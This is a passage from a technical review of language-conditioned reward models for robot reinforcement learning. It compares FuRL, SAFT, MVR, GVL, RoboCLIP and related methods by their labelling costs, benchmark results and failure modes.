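Ziakas and Russo call both VITA and the raw CLIP score zero-shot, although VITA was trained on 2,986 robot demonstrations with a progress value on every frame and raw CLIP was trained on none. Ma and colleagues call GVL zero-shot because it works "without any robot or task specific training", and *TOPReward* uses the term for scores that need no reward-model training. *RoboValue* has a looser standard, which VITA meets. Its zero-shot track admits any released model that gets no demonstrations or adaptation for the task at hand.

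The model also meets the definition of a zero-shot reward, which is computed without training on the target domain, but only in the nine changed sets and Meta-World. The score of 0.782 is from the kitchen it trained on. The nine sets come from the same large collection of robot videos as the training data, and two of them show the same toy kitchen with a different robot, so most of the shifts are moderate. "Zero-shot transfer" would describe the result better. A lab with a new arm may be able to use the model without labelling anything, because someone else has already recorded the demonstrations.

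## Correcting the reward while the policy is being trained

The test-time updates in VITA use no labels, so they cannot teach the model that a gripper stopped beside a closed door has failed. An agent that trains with a sparse task reward already collects this information, and Fu and colleagues use it to correct the encoder's reward while the policy is learning from that reward. Their method, FuRL, combines a trainable reward with a second agent that helps find the first success.

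### The heads and the ranking loss

Fu and colleagues freeze the encoder (LIV in their main experiments) and put a projection head on each side. Each head is a two-layer network that turns the encoder's vector into 64 numbers. With $f_T$ as the head for the sentence vector $u$ and $f_I$ as the head for the image vector $v_t$, the agent's reward is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{VLM}}, \qquad r_t^{\text{VLM}} = \cos\big(f_T(u),\, f_I(v_t)\big)$$

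where $\rho$ is 0.05. For an encoder with 512-number vectors, such a head has about 148,000 weights. They also subtract 1 from the task reward, so the agent gets -1 per step until it succeeds and 0 when it does.

The heads train on pairs of frames. If frame $a$ should score higher than frame $b$, the loss for the pair is

$$\ell(a, b) = \max\big(0,\; r^{\text{VLM}}(b) - r^{\text{VLM}}(a) + \delta\big)$$

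with a margin $\delta$ of 0.1. The pairs come from three comparisons:

- **Success against failure.** A frame from a successful episode should score higher than a frame from a failed one.
- **Late against early.** Within a successful episode, a frame should score higher than the one ten steps before it.
- **Near the goal image against far from it.** Before any success exists, the program takes two frames from failed episodes and measures how far their vectors lie from the vector of a goal image. If one frame is closer by more than 0.2, it should score higher.

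In this example with invented scores, a frame from a failed episode shows the gripper parked beside a closed door and scores 0.24, while a frame from a successful episode shows it pulling the handle and scores 0.21. The loss is 0.24 - 0.21 + 0.1 = 0.13, so the training step lowers the score of the parked frame and raises the other. Suppose the scores are 0.20 and 0.35 after more training. Then 0.20 - 0.35 + 0.1 = -0.05, which is negative, so the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the heads unless the gap shrinks below 0.1 again. The agent's extra reward per step has fallen from 0.0120 to 0.0100 for the parked frame and risen from 0.0105 to 0.0175 for pulling the handle.

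Like InfoNCE, the loss depends only on differences, and Fu and colleagues give this as the reason the corrected reward doesn't reach 1 when the expert presses the button. The reward near the goal is still higher than it was before the correction.

Every frame of a successful episode counts as a success frame, even the first, before the arm has moved. Failed episodes start with nearly the same picture. The heads must give two such pictures nearly equal scores, so the pair's loss stays at about 0.1 and its effects on the two scores cancel. Over many pairs, a picture's score should roughly reflect how often it appears in successes compared with failures. The parked gripper appears almost only in failures, so its score drops. A gripper approaching the handle appears in both, so the order of those frames has to come from the late-against-early comparison.

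That comparison requires the cosine to rise by 0.1 every ten frames. A cosine has a range of 2, so it can keep rising at that rate for only about 200 frames. In the expert recordings that Fu and colleagues plot, success comes after about 80 steps, well within that limit. In much longer episodes, some of the pairs would always have a positive loss. As with demonstrations, an episode with a retry teaches the heads a partly wrong order.

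### Finding the first success

The success-against-failure and late-against-early comparisons need at least one successful episode. If the uncorrected reward leads the agent to hold the gripper beside the door, the agent may never succeed, and then the reward never gets corrected.

Giving the encoder's reward a small weight doesn't solve this. Until the first success, the task reward is -1 at every step whatever the agent does, so only the encoder's reward distinguishes one action from another, even at a weight of 0.05.

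The goal image is one solution, but a weak one. The frozen encoder computes the distances, and it may place an image of the parked gripper closer to the goal image of the open door than an image of the gripper on the handle. Fu and colleagues also use a single goal image per task, even when the goal moves between episodes, because they only want it to help tell two failures apart.

The main remedy is a second agent that trains on the task reward alone. Both agents use soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for varied actions and can learn from steps another policy took. At the start of each episode, the program randomly picks a turn length of 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and the two agents take turns of that length controlling the arm until the episode ends. All steps go into a shared store, and each agent learns from the whole store with its own reward. Fu and colleagues call this relay,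 after earlier work in which policies hand control to one another, and they evaluate only the agent that gets the language reward.

Relay should help because the two agents fail in different ways. The language reward often leads the arm to the right area, which random movement rarely does, but then keeps it there. The task-only agent gets no reward for staying, so when it takes over beside the door, its varied movements may hit the handle and produce an accidental success, and one success is enough to start correcting the language reward.

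According to the description of the experiments, relay switches off once the store contains 2,500 frames from successful episodes, but in the pseudocode it switches off after any success. Waiting for 2,500 frames seems safer for a reimplementation, because one lucky episode gives the heads very few success frames to learn from.

### Results on ten sparse-reward tasks

Fu and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks with a million steps of training each. The goal was hidden and stayed in one place throughout a run. These are average success rates in percent over five runs:

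| Task | Task reward only | Plus raw encoder reward | Plus relay, no correction | FuRL without goal image | Full FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Open door | 50 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Close drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open drawer | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Insert peg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick and place puck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
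| Push puck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Reach position | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Close window | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Open window | 80 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **37** | **28** | **54** | **70** | **76** |

Each run scored either 0% or 100% because the final policy and the simulator were both deterministic, so each cell gives the percentage of five runs that succeeded. Five such runs can't produce the 50% reported for door-opening, so that cell must contain an error or use a different number of runs. The goal image raised success from 70% to 76%, a gain of three runs out of 50, two on pushing and one on the button. The 11-run gap between relay alone and full FuRL is much more convincing.

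No method solved peg insertion or pick-and-place. Both tasks require the arm to grasp an object and then carry it somewhere, and Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of learning two skills in a row from a sparse reward. If neither agent ever succeeds by chance, the method's success-against-failure and late-against-early comparisons never start.

When the goal position changed in every episode, the average over the same ten tasks was 49.8% for the task reward alone, 57.4% for relay and 64.6% for full FuRL. The task-only agent did better than it had with a fixed goal, possibly because a moving goal sometimes lands where the arm can easily reach it, which brings an early success. Full FuRL led relay by about 7 points, but the averages had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 across the five runs, so chance could account for part of the lead.

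FuRL's success rate fell most on pushing, from 80% to 6%. The trained policy had not learned to grasp the puck and only shoved it, which fails more often when the goal is far away. The arm also sometimes hides the goal or the puck from the camera, and a reward computed from a single image can't account for what is hidden.

The method also works with plain CLIP, where it averaged 70%, compared with 38% for a baseline that used the raw score and the task reward. The baseline also had no relay, so this comparison changes two things at once. In another test, the policy received camera images instead of exact positions. The method learned window-opening much faster than the baseline in that test, but each run took about 6.5 hours instead of 3.

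### What the comparisons isolate

In the table, adding relay to the raw encoder reward raised the average from 28% to 54%, and correcting the reward with success labels raised it further to 70%. In the ablations, the agent failed completely at the button and the door without relay, and did worse than the full method throughout without the correction. Leaving out either the goal-image stage or the comparisons that use successes made learning slower or less stable.

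It is harder to tell how much the language contributed. Fu and colleagues did not test two alternating agents that both trained on the task reward alone, so part of the relay gain may not come from the encoder. A version without the pretrained encoder's vectors did worse than the full method but better than SAC alone, so some of the gain comes from the success labels and the exploration.

Another baseline passed the LIV vectors through fixed random heads, which scrambles the relation between image and sentence. It averaged 24%, against 28% for the raw LIV reward. The difference is two runs out of 50, so the raw reward was hardly more useful than a scrambled one on these tasks.

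In the corrected reward, each pair of heads trains on one task with one instruction, so the text head always receives the same vector and can learn to output any fixed target. The images and success labels then determine what the reward measures. Replacing the instruction with the word "None" usually made learning worse on the two tasks Fu and colleagues tried, which suggests that the wording matters at the start, before there are successes to learn from. They present this result as curves, and it may vary between runs.

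The most important condition is access to the true success signal. It provides part of the agent's reward, sorts the episodes for the ranking loss, trains the second agent and determines when relay stops. In Meta-World, a program reads it from the simulator without error. If it came from a success detector with false positives, every frame of a wrongly accepted episode would enter the loss as a success, and the correction would teach the heads to reward that behavior. The agents that scored 0% on all ten tasks with the two zero-shot rewards received no task reward, so the gap between them and FuRL is weak evidence of the correction's value.

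### Old rewards in stored experience

SAC learns from a store of past steps, and a changing reward makes the stored rewards wrong. Suppose the program saved a parked frame when it scored 0.24, and the heads have since lowered that score to 0.05. If the program keeps the old score, each replay of the step credits the agent with an extra 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays parked indefinitely appears to collect about 0.95 too much, which is close to the reward of 1 for a step of success. In these experiments, the store holds a million steps and training lasts just as long, so the program never discards the oldest steps.

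The solution is to recompute the reward whenever the program reads a step from the store. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose method *MVR* learns a reward from videos during training, state that an algorithm of this type must recalculate its stored rewards after each update of the reward model. This takes little compute with a frozen encoder, because the program only reruns the small head on stored image vectors, whereas a method that tunes the encoder has to process the images again. *MVR* needs no images at this step, because its reward is a small network that reads the robot's joint angles and other state variables.

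Recomputing rewards doesn't immediately correct the agent's value network, which estimates future rewards from past ones. That network reflects the old reward until it has trained on enough corrected steps, so it keeps lagging behind if the heads change quickly. A low learning rate for the heads should reduce this lag.

Algorithms such as PPO learn only from the latest batch of episodes and then discard it. They therefore have no stored rewards to become outdated when the reward model changes, but they need more steps in total. Some researchers keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, a frozen vision-language model scores the robot's progress while PPO refines the policy. The model is too slow to run at every step, so the program queries it at intervals and reuses the last score in between.

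Rewards can also change while the networks that compute them stay fixed. *Found-RL* (2026), a method for simulated driving, compares CLIP's score for the action the car took with its scores for other actions. It subtracts the running average of this margin, divides by the running standard deviation and limits the result to between -1 and 1. If the margin is 0.10 and the running average and deviation are both 0.05, the bonus is 1. Once the car has improved enough to raise the average to 0.10, the same action in the same situation earns 0. This keeps the bonus on a stable scale, but the value network again has to learn a target that keeps changing.

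### New exploits and narrow heads

Correcting the reward during training provides feedback that labels collected beforehand cannot. When the policy finds a false positive and returns to it, those episodes fail, so the store fills with frames that the heads need to score lower. But the correction always comes after the policy has exploited the error, and lowering the reward for one false positive may lead the policy to another. The method also depends on successes continuing to appear in the store for comparison.

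Changing how the score enters the reward limits what an exploit can earn. Potential-based shaping rewards the change in a score $\Phi$, as VIP and LIV do, but discounts the later score:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(o_{t+1}) - \Phi(o_t)$$

The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum over an episode. If the program counts the potential of the final state as zero, the total is $-\Phi(o_0)$ for every policy that starts from the same frame. The shaping then can't change which policy is best, however inaccurate $\Phi$ is, whereas the plain score times 0.05 can. While the heads are changing, the program should compute both terms with the same version of the heads, or the cancellation fails.

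*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives such a potential from a vision-language model and adds the shaping to a sparse reward. Agents learned faster with the shaping than with the sparse reward alone on Meta-World and in a simulated kitchen, over five runs per setting, though progress in the kitchen was slower and less reliable. The shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but before the first success a wrong potential can still pull the agent towards a state that has high potential but isn't the goal.

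The corrected heads are also narrow. Each is trained on one task, one sentence and one scene, so learning "open the drawer" does not prepare it for "close the drawer". Fu and colleagues list joint training on several tasks and tests on a real robot as future work. Because the encoder is frozen, the original CLIP or LIV vectors are still available for the next task.

### Later tests of FuRL

Other groups have since used FuRL as a baseline, and their results only partly agree with the original paper's. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran FuRL in *MARVL*, using the original code on eight Meta-World tasks with five runs each. As in the original paper, FuRL and relay explored better than the task reward alone, but they often stopped improving at a mediocre success rate. The method proposed in *MARVL* did better on all eight tasks. The paper reports these results as learning curves.

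Zhou and colleagues also plotted the corrected reward over an expert's button-pressing episode. It was negative throughout, which they take as a sign that image and text are still misaligned. Negative rewards are harmless in themselves if all episodes have the same length, but the fluctuations in the curve are a more serious problem.

Part of their remedy also uses data from the agent's training. Agents can collect many small positive scores for irrelevant actions, so the program records the scores during the first 10,000 steps, sets a threshold $\theta$ at a chosen quantile of them, and passes each later score through

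$$r^{\text{VLM}} = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tilde r - \theta)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. With invented values of 0.25 for $\theta$ and 100 for $\kappa$, a background score of 0.20 becomes 0.007 and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.993. Without this step, success on the button task collapsed during training. The threshold reflects the states an untrained arm visits, so it may not filter out a false positive that the policy discovers later.

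*LaGEA* (2025) proposes giving the agent feedback in natural language and tests this on four tasks from the Fetch suite, which simulates a different robot arm from Meta-World's. Average success was 34.2% for the task reward alone, 37.5% for relay, 44.2% for FuRL and 51.7% for LaGEA. The methods rank in the same order as on Meta-World, but the gains are much smaller, with FuRL improving on the task reward by 10 points instead of 39. The paper calls LaGEA's lead over FuRL a 17% absolute improvement, but the lead is 7.5 points, or 17% in relative terms.

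The worst result comes from Luo and colleagues, who ran FuRL on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. They updated its reward on a slower schedule similar to their own method's, because these tasks take ten million steps. The table shows average returns over three runs for their own method and the task reward, next to their result for FuRL:

| Task | Task reward only | FuRL | *MVR* |
|---|---|---|---|
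| Stand | 577 | 30 | 919 |
| Run | 648 | 13 | 749 |
| Slide | 515 | 20 | 735 |
| Sit (hard version) | 512 | 25 | 757 |

They suggest that successes are so rare in these tasks that FuRL has nothing to learn from. This fits the first-success problem but can't be the whole explanation, because FuRL's agent also received the task reward and still did far worse than an agent with the task reward alone. The changed schedule and a weight chosen for a reward of 0 or 1 may also have hurt. Their rerun of the original RoboCLIP code did just as poorly, with a return of 37 for standing, which suggests the older methods needed more retuning for humanoids. The experiment shows that FuRL doesn't transfer to a new benchmark without further work, but it is weaker evidence on whether correcting a reward online can work there.

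### Correcting without a success signal

Several recent methods use no success labels when they update a language reward during training. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on known properties of the task instead. Its method, SAFT, tunes a CLIP image network with LoRA after each batch of episodes, changing about 180,000 weights, or 0.2% of the model. The policy gets only the encoder's reward.

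One of their losses uses symmetry. A pole tilted 15 degrees to the left is as good as one tilted 15 degrees to the right, so an image and its mirror image should get the same score. An image flipped upside down should get a different one. With $r^+$ for the scores of the equivalent images and $r^-$ for those of the different ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{std}(r, r^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{std}(r, r^-)$$

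Suppose the tilted pole scores 0.26, its mirror image 0.22 and the upside-down image 0.24. The standard deviation is 0.02 between the tilted pole and its mirror image and 0.01 between the tilted pole and the upside-down image, so the loss is (0.02 - 0.01) / 2 = 0.005. If tuning changes the scores to 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, the loss falls to (0 - 0.04) / 2 = -0.02. It would fall by the same amount if the upside-down image scored 0.32 instead of 0.16, because a standard deviation doesn't depend on which score is higher. The other loss trains the reward to change in proportion to the robot's state, and it doesn't depend on the direction of the change either. The encoder must therefore already rank states roughly correctly, as Koussios and colleagues say. SAFT reduces noise but can't correct a reward that is fundamentally wrong about the task.

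They measured the EPIC distance to the true reward before and after tuning, with five runs per task:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.296 | 0.261 |

By the formula for this distance, the correlation with the true reward rose from about 0.63 to 0.85 for the pole but only from 0.76 to 0.80 for the robot arm. Policies also learned faster with the tuned reward. However, to have a controlled starting point, Koussios and colleagues first trained the CLIP encoder on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. The agent got no true rewards after that, but the results don't show how well SAFT would work when starting from an unadapted CLIP on a contact task such as opening a door.

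The number of comparisons between pairs of episodes that a preference-based method would need to match SAFT ranged from about 670 for the car to 13,500 for the robot arm. *Preference VLM* calls human feedback essential for correcting the score on fine-grained tasks. SAFT can save some of that feedback when the task has a usable symmetry, but someone has to identify the symmetry and choose the loss for every environment.

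*MVR* replaces labels with the agent's own best episodes. A frozen video-text model scores videos of the agent from four camera angles, and the highest-scoring videos form a reference set. A small network $f$ learns to rank the robot's states in the same order as the video scores. The extra reward for a state $s$ is the average of $\ln\sigma(f(s) - f(s'))$ over reference states $s'$. A reference state contributes -3.05 if $f(s)$ is 3 below its value, and -0.69 if the two are equal. Once the agent behaves like the references, the formula therefore gives an extra reward near -0.69, not zero as Luo and colleagues say, and the incentive to raise $f$ further drops by about half. In successful episodes of the sitting task, they measured that the extra reward fell to about 23% of its early size.

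The reference set contains whatever the video model scores highest, so a convincing failure could enter it, and the agent depends on the task reward to steer it away from such failures. With the language reward alone, returns stayed below 10 on all four humanoid tasks tested. On Meta-World, an agent trained with the video reward and a sparse success signal, in place of the hand-written task reward, reached an average success of 51%, compared with 44% for an agent using the hand-written reward and no video. No result is reported for the sparse signal alone, so it's unclear how much the video reward added.

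A larger model can also supply the labels during training. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) learns a reward from ratings that Gemini 1.5 Pro gives to the agent's behavior, with a budget of 10,000 queries on Meta-World. This removes the need for a simulator's success signal, but the ratings can contain false positives, like the full marks another Gemini model gave for a closed drawer. Training on such a label with a ranking loss would raise the state's score when it should lower it.

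## Weighing the labels needed against zero-shot specification

A zero-shot reward needs one sentence per task. Every fix described so far needs more, and a researcher who already has the necessary labels may not need a language reward at all. The table lists what the main methods require and the gain from each, which is the change from the unadapted reward to the adapted one, or from the nearest baseline if nobody measured the unadapted reward.

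| Method | Label | Who or what supplies it | How many | Gain | Success signal needed? | New instructions tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palo and colleagues | Caption for each image | A program that reads simulator positions | About 1,000 images | No figure (no threshold worked before tuning) | No | No |
| LIV | Demonstration with an instruction | A person or a program | 50 per kitchen task | Planning success in the kitchen from 1.3% to 20.0% | No | Only random sentences, as a control |
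| ARP | Demonstration with actions | An expert agent | 500 for CoinRun | Result on test levels from 63.3% to 72.4% of the expert's | No | Yes, with gains of 2 and 5 points |
| ReWiND | Demonstration with an instruction | A scripted policy | 100, plus a large general dataset | Ranking correlation from 0.18 to 0.82 | Yes, from a person | Yes, 17 tasks |
| RoboReward | Score from 1 to 5 | Language models, and people for some real trials | 45,072 examples | Average error from 0.89 to 0.67 points | No | Two tasks in new scenes |
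| VITA | Position of each frame in a demonstration | The recording itself | 2,986 demonstrations | VOC from 0.038 to 0.782 in the training kitchen | No, but only offline training | Yes |
| FuRL | Success signal | The simulator | One per step, for up to a million steps per task | Average success on ten tasks from 28% to 76%, partly from a second agent | Yes | No |

The gains are in different units and come from tasks of very different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The other columns are more useful for estimating labour. FuRL, for example, needs a new success signal for every task. ReWiND and RoboReward are not contrastive encoders and are in the table for comparison.

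### What the labels already give away

Suppose a program reads the objects' positions from a simulator and writes the caption "the red object is on top of the blue object". To do this, it has to check whether the red object is on the blue one, so it could return a reward of 1 when the check passes. An encoder trained on the captions can at best reproduce this reward, more slowly and with errors.

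Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) come close to a pure case of this in *Rewarding DINO*. They froze an image network and a small sentence encoder and, using 770 episodes from 24 tasks, trained a head on top to predict rewards that the simulator had computed from exact positions. The head learned from pairs of states to give the higher score to the one with the higher simulator reward. On new episodes, it ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by a moderate amount. They then trained policies from scratch on eight of the same tasks. The policies read the objects' positions directly, and their reward was the simulator's sparse success signal plus the head's score, added as potential-based shaping. The success signal alone solved only some of the tasks, and most needed either the simulator's dense reward or the predicted one.

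The predicted reward worked, but in a setting where the original reward was already available. Krack and colleagues chose that setting so they could check the head against a known answer. The result doesn't show that anyone should train a simulated robot this way.

Demonstrations raise a similar problem, since a researcher can train a policy to copy them without any reward. A reward that needs 50 demonstrations per task must therefore produce a better policy than copying those 50 would. The number of demonstrations matters a lot. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm five demonstrations each of opening a box and inserting a peg, then let it practise with reinforcement learning. With only a success classifier as the reward, the robot failed all 20 test trials on both tasks after 40 minutes of practice. When they added a dense reward learned from five demonstrations,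 it succeeded in all 20 on both tasks after 20 minutes. The comparison did not include a policy trained only to copy the demonstrations.

Finally, a success signal is already a reward, so if a program or a person can tell that the door is open, the agent can train on that. FuRL makes learning faster, but the agent didn't need that speedup to learn to close a drawer.

### What an adapted encoder can still add

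The redundancy argument is strong for one task in one simulator, but weaker when the researcher wants to use the reward where no labels exist.

Real images are the clearest example, because the simulator's check for "red on blue" can't run on a camera picture, while an encoder trained on simulator captions can at least try to score one. The evidence that it scores them accurately is poor. Di Palo and colleagues ran one test on real images and reported no accuracy figure. Krack and colleagues trained on a simulated copy of a scene, then plotted predicted rewards along expert recordings of a real arm picking up a cube. The curves look sensible, but there was no true reward to compare them with, and nobody trained a policy on the predicted rewards.

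Old robot recordings made without storing the objects' positions are another case, because repeating the work with a person in the loop would be expensive. Xiao and colleagues used an adapted CLIP to label 80,000 such recordings with instructions after people had described 2,800.

One encoder can also serve many instructions, which is the most important reply to the objection that adaptation needs labels. A hand-written check or a success classifier without text input handles only one task. If an adapted encoder works as well on new instructions as on earlier ones, the number of labels needed per task falls with each new task.

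### A break-even example

Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to write a caption and 6 seconds to mark an image as a success or a failure. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

Writing a thousand captions to adapt the encoder takes 500 minutes. The alternative is to train a separate success classifier for each task. Labeling the 200 images for each classifier takes 20 minutes. The adapted encoder also needs 50 labeled images per task, because its threshold must be set on held-out data, and labeling those takes 5 minutes.

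| Tasks | Captions plus thresholds, in total | Per task | Separate classifiers, in total | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 min | 505 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| 10 | 550 min | 55 min | 200 min | 20 min |
| 100 | 1,000 min | 10 min | 2,000 min | 20 min |

With $n$ tasks, captioning takes $500 + 5n$ minutes and separate labelling takes $20n$. The times are equal at $n = 500/15$, or about 33 tasks. A lab with ten tasks should label each one separately.

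This generously assumes that the same thousand captions cover all the tasks. Di Palo and colleagues' thousand pairs covered nine sentences about three objects. If each new task needs 20 more captions, the total becomes $500 + 15n$ and the break-even point moves to 100 tasks. If each needs 30, captioning never breaks even. The adapted encoder's value therefore depends almost entirely on how well it handles instructions and objects that its captions didn't mention.

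A program could write the captions, which would save most of the 500 minutes. But that program could usually compute the reward too, so the captions are worth making only for images on which it can't run.

The unadapted encoder needs only the 5 minutes of checking per task, so if it passes the check, it takes the least human time for any number of tasks. Larger encoders have given better zero-shot rewards, so it's worth repeating the check when a larger one comes out, before collecting captions.

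### New objects, new wordings, new robots

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a tuned contrastive reward performs when the scene changes. They tuned LIV on five demonstrations for each of eight Meta-world tasks. Then, without further tuning, they moved the objects and the gripper by 40 centimetres, turned the camera by 30 degrees, or changed the objects' colour and size. They ran the same tests on their own method, FLORA, and on a version of ReWiND that also trained on the five demonstrations.

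They measured VOC on successful episodes ("frame order" in the table below). They also measured how well the reward ranked a mixture of ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random episodes, using the benchmark's hand-written reward as the reference.

| Test scenes | Measurement | LIV, untuned | LIV, tuned | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | Frame order | -0.13 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
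| | Ranking of episodes | -0.03 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Positions moved | Frame order | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| | Ranking of episodes | -0.08 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Camera turned | Frame order | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Ranking of episodes | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Objects changed | Frame order | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Ranking of episodes | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

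Tuning on five demonstrations improved LIV a great deal, and most of the improvement remained after the changes. But the tuned reward ranked episodes poorly even in familiar scenes. Video-Language Critic, a video model trained on the same demonstrations, did worse, scoring 0.86 on frame order (VOC) but 0.01 on ranking. VOC alone would not have shown the poor ranking.

The changes reduced success more on the real arm. Xu and colleagues reused the box-opening rewards, without retraining them, to train new policies for 30 minutes each. With ReWiND's reward, the policy opened the box in 10 of 20 trials after a 5-centimetre shift, in none after a 10-centimetre shift, in 2 with the camera turned by about 45 degrees, and in none with either of two new boxes. With FLORA's reward, it succeeded in 15 to 20 trials in every case.

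New wording seems to be the easiest change for the reward to handle. When Krack and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, the share of correctly ordered pairs dropped by only 0.002. They had trained on several phrasings per task, and the frozen sentence encoder already places paraphrases close together.

New tasks are much harder. The same model had trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one, and on closing it ordered only 0.51 of pairs correctly, compared with 0.93 before. Chance is 0.50. Part of the drop comes from the test, because the simulator's reward for closing a drawer is nearly always 0 or 1, while the model predicts values in between. On expert episodes alone, its rank correlation was still 0.72. The paper concludes that the rewards generalise across task variations, which is a fair description of the expert episodes, but an agent learning from scratch would mostly produce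 non-expert episodes.

There is even less evidence about new robots. VITA's VOC held up on other arms, but its policies learned only from fixed recordings. None of the contrastive encoders in the first table has guided trial-and-error training on a type of robot missing from its tuning data, so it is unknown whether a tuned CLIP would carry over to a new arm.

### One demonstration and a frozen video encoder

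Several groups have tried to avoid adaptation altogether. *RoboCLIP*, for example, replaces the image encoder with S3D, a video encoder trained on short clips of people doing everyday things, each paired with a text description. The agent gets no reward until the end of a 128-frame episode. The reward is the dot product of two vectors, one encoding 32 frames sampled from the episode and the other encoding the task description.

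The task description can be a sentence or a single video. With sentences such as "robot closing green drawer", agents learned to complete three Meta-world tasks (closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button). With one demonstration video per task, they completed three tasks in a simulated kitchen whose images look nothing like S3D's training data. Videos that didn't show the robot, such as an animation of a hand pushing a button and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge, also worked for some Meta-world tasks.

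The paper compares this with two imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL, which infer a reward from demonstrations. Both received the exact positions from one demonstration but earned less than half as much true reward on the three tasks with sentences. These methods normally need far more demonstrations, so the comparison is of little use to someone who has fifty.

The design leads the agent to copy the style of the demonstration as well as its outcome. In one case the demonstrator opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist, and the policy learned the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Adding a second or third demonstration made the reward worse, possibly because the method effectively averages their vectors, and the average may not resemble the vector of a successful video.

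On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup, the arm approached the object but didn't complete the task. The researchers fixed this by continuing the training with one demonstration that included the robot's actions. The method saves a great deal of labelling, but it still needs a success signal, because the researchers chose the best version of each policy by its true task reward. They acknowledge that on a real robot a person would have to monitor the training.

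### Prompting a generative model

GVL needs no training. It takes 30 frames from a video, shuffles all but the first, and prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the percentage of the task completed at each frame. The first frame serves as a reference because many videos would look equally plausible in reverse.

The method depends on showing the model other frames for comparison and shuffling them so that it can't infer the answer from their order. When Ma and colleagues gave the frames in order, the model mostly produced steadily rising numbers, whatever the video showed. When they asked about one frame at a time, VOC on one robot dataset was -0.08, against 0.74 for the full method.

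It can also learn from examples in the prompt. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median VOC rose from 0.12 without an example to 0.37 with one shuffled demonstration of the same task. More examples helped further, up to the five that Ma and colleagues tried, and so did videos of people doing the task. This takes very little in-domain data and no training.

To detect success, the method accepts episodes with a VOC above 0.5. Ma and colleagues tested this on simulated episodes, about half of them failures. Precision was 0.71 without an example and 0.85 with one, at a recall of about 0.7. Asking the same model directly whether the robot had succeeded gave a precision of 0.33.

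The policy results are more mixed. Ma and colleagues trained a real two-armed robot to copy recordings, and gave each recorded action the weight

$$w_k = e^{\tau (v_{k+1} - v_k)}$$

where $v_k$ is the predicted progress at step $k$ and $\tau$ sets the strength. With an invented $\tau$ of 10, an action that raises progress by 0.05 counts 1.65 times and one that lowers it by 0.05 counts 0.61 times. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, the weighting helped on four, made no difference on one and hurt on two. Average success was 57% with it and 54% without, so there's almost no overall gain. The two tasks where it hurt, opening a drawer and removing gears, also had the lowest VOC scores (0.09 and 0.19), and the camera above the table could hardly see what was going on. At least a researcher could have found that out beforehand.

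### General robot reward models

A third approach is to adapt a model once, on data from many robots, in the hope that it won't need adapting again. *Large Reward Models* starts from Qwen3-VL, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, and tunes it on recordings from 24 sources, of which twenty are real-robot datasets, two show people handling objects and two come from simulators. The labels need no manual annotation, because a program samples eleven frames from each video and labels them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0 by their position in time. The researchers trained three separate models this way, one to estimate progress, one to judge whether the task is complete and one to pick the better of two frames.

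On held-out frames, tuning cut the average error in estimating progress from 0.378 to 0.302. Accuracy in judging completion barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.4%.

They then used the models to improve a pretrained robot policy in a simulator that wasn't in the training data. The policy's success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress model and to 60.7% with the simulator's own reward. Adding up the outputs of all three models gave 55.3%, no better than the original policy. The table below shows the other reward models that went through the same training.

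| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| Robometer | 57.4% ± 1.2 |
| RoboReward | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
| TOPReward | 51.1% ± 1.6 |
| *Large Reward Models*, progress | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |

The researchers trained one policy per reward and evaluated it with five random seeds, so the spreads don't include variation between training runs. A gain of 3 points could easily be noise. Even a perfect reward gained only 5 points in this test, which left little room to separate good reward models from bad ones.

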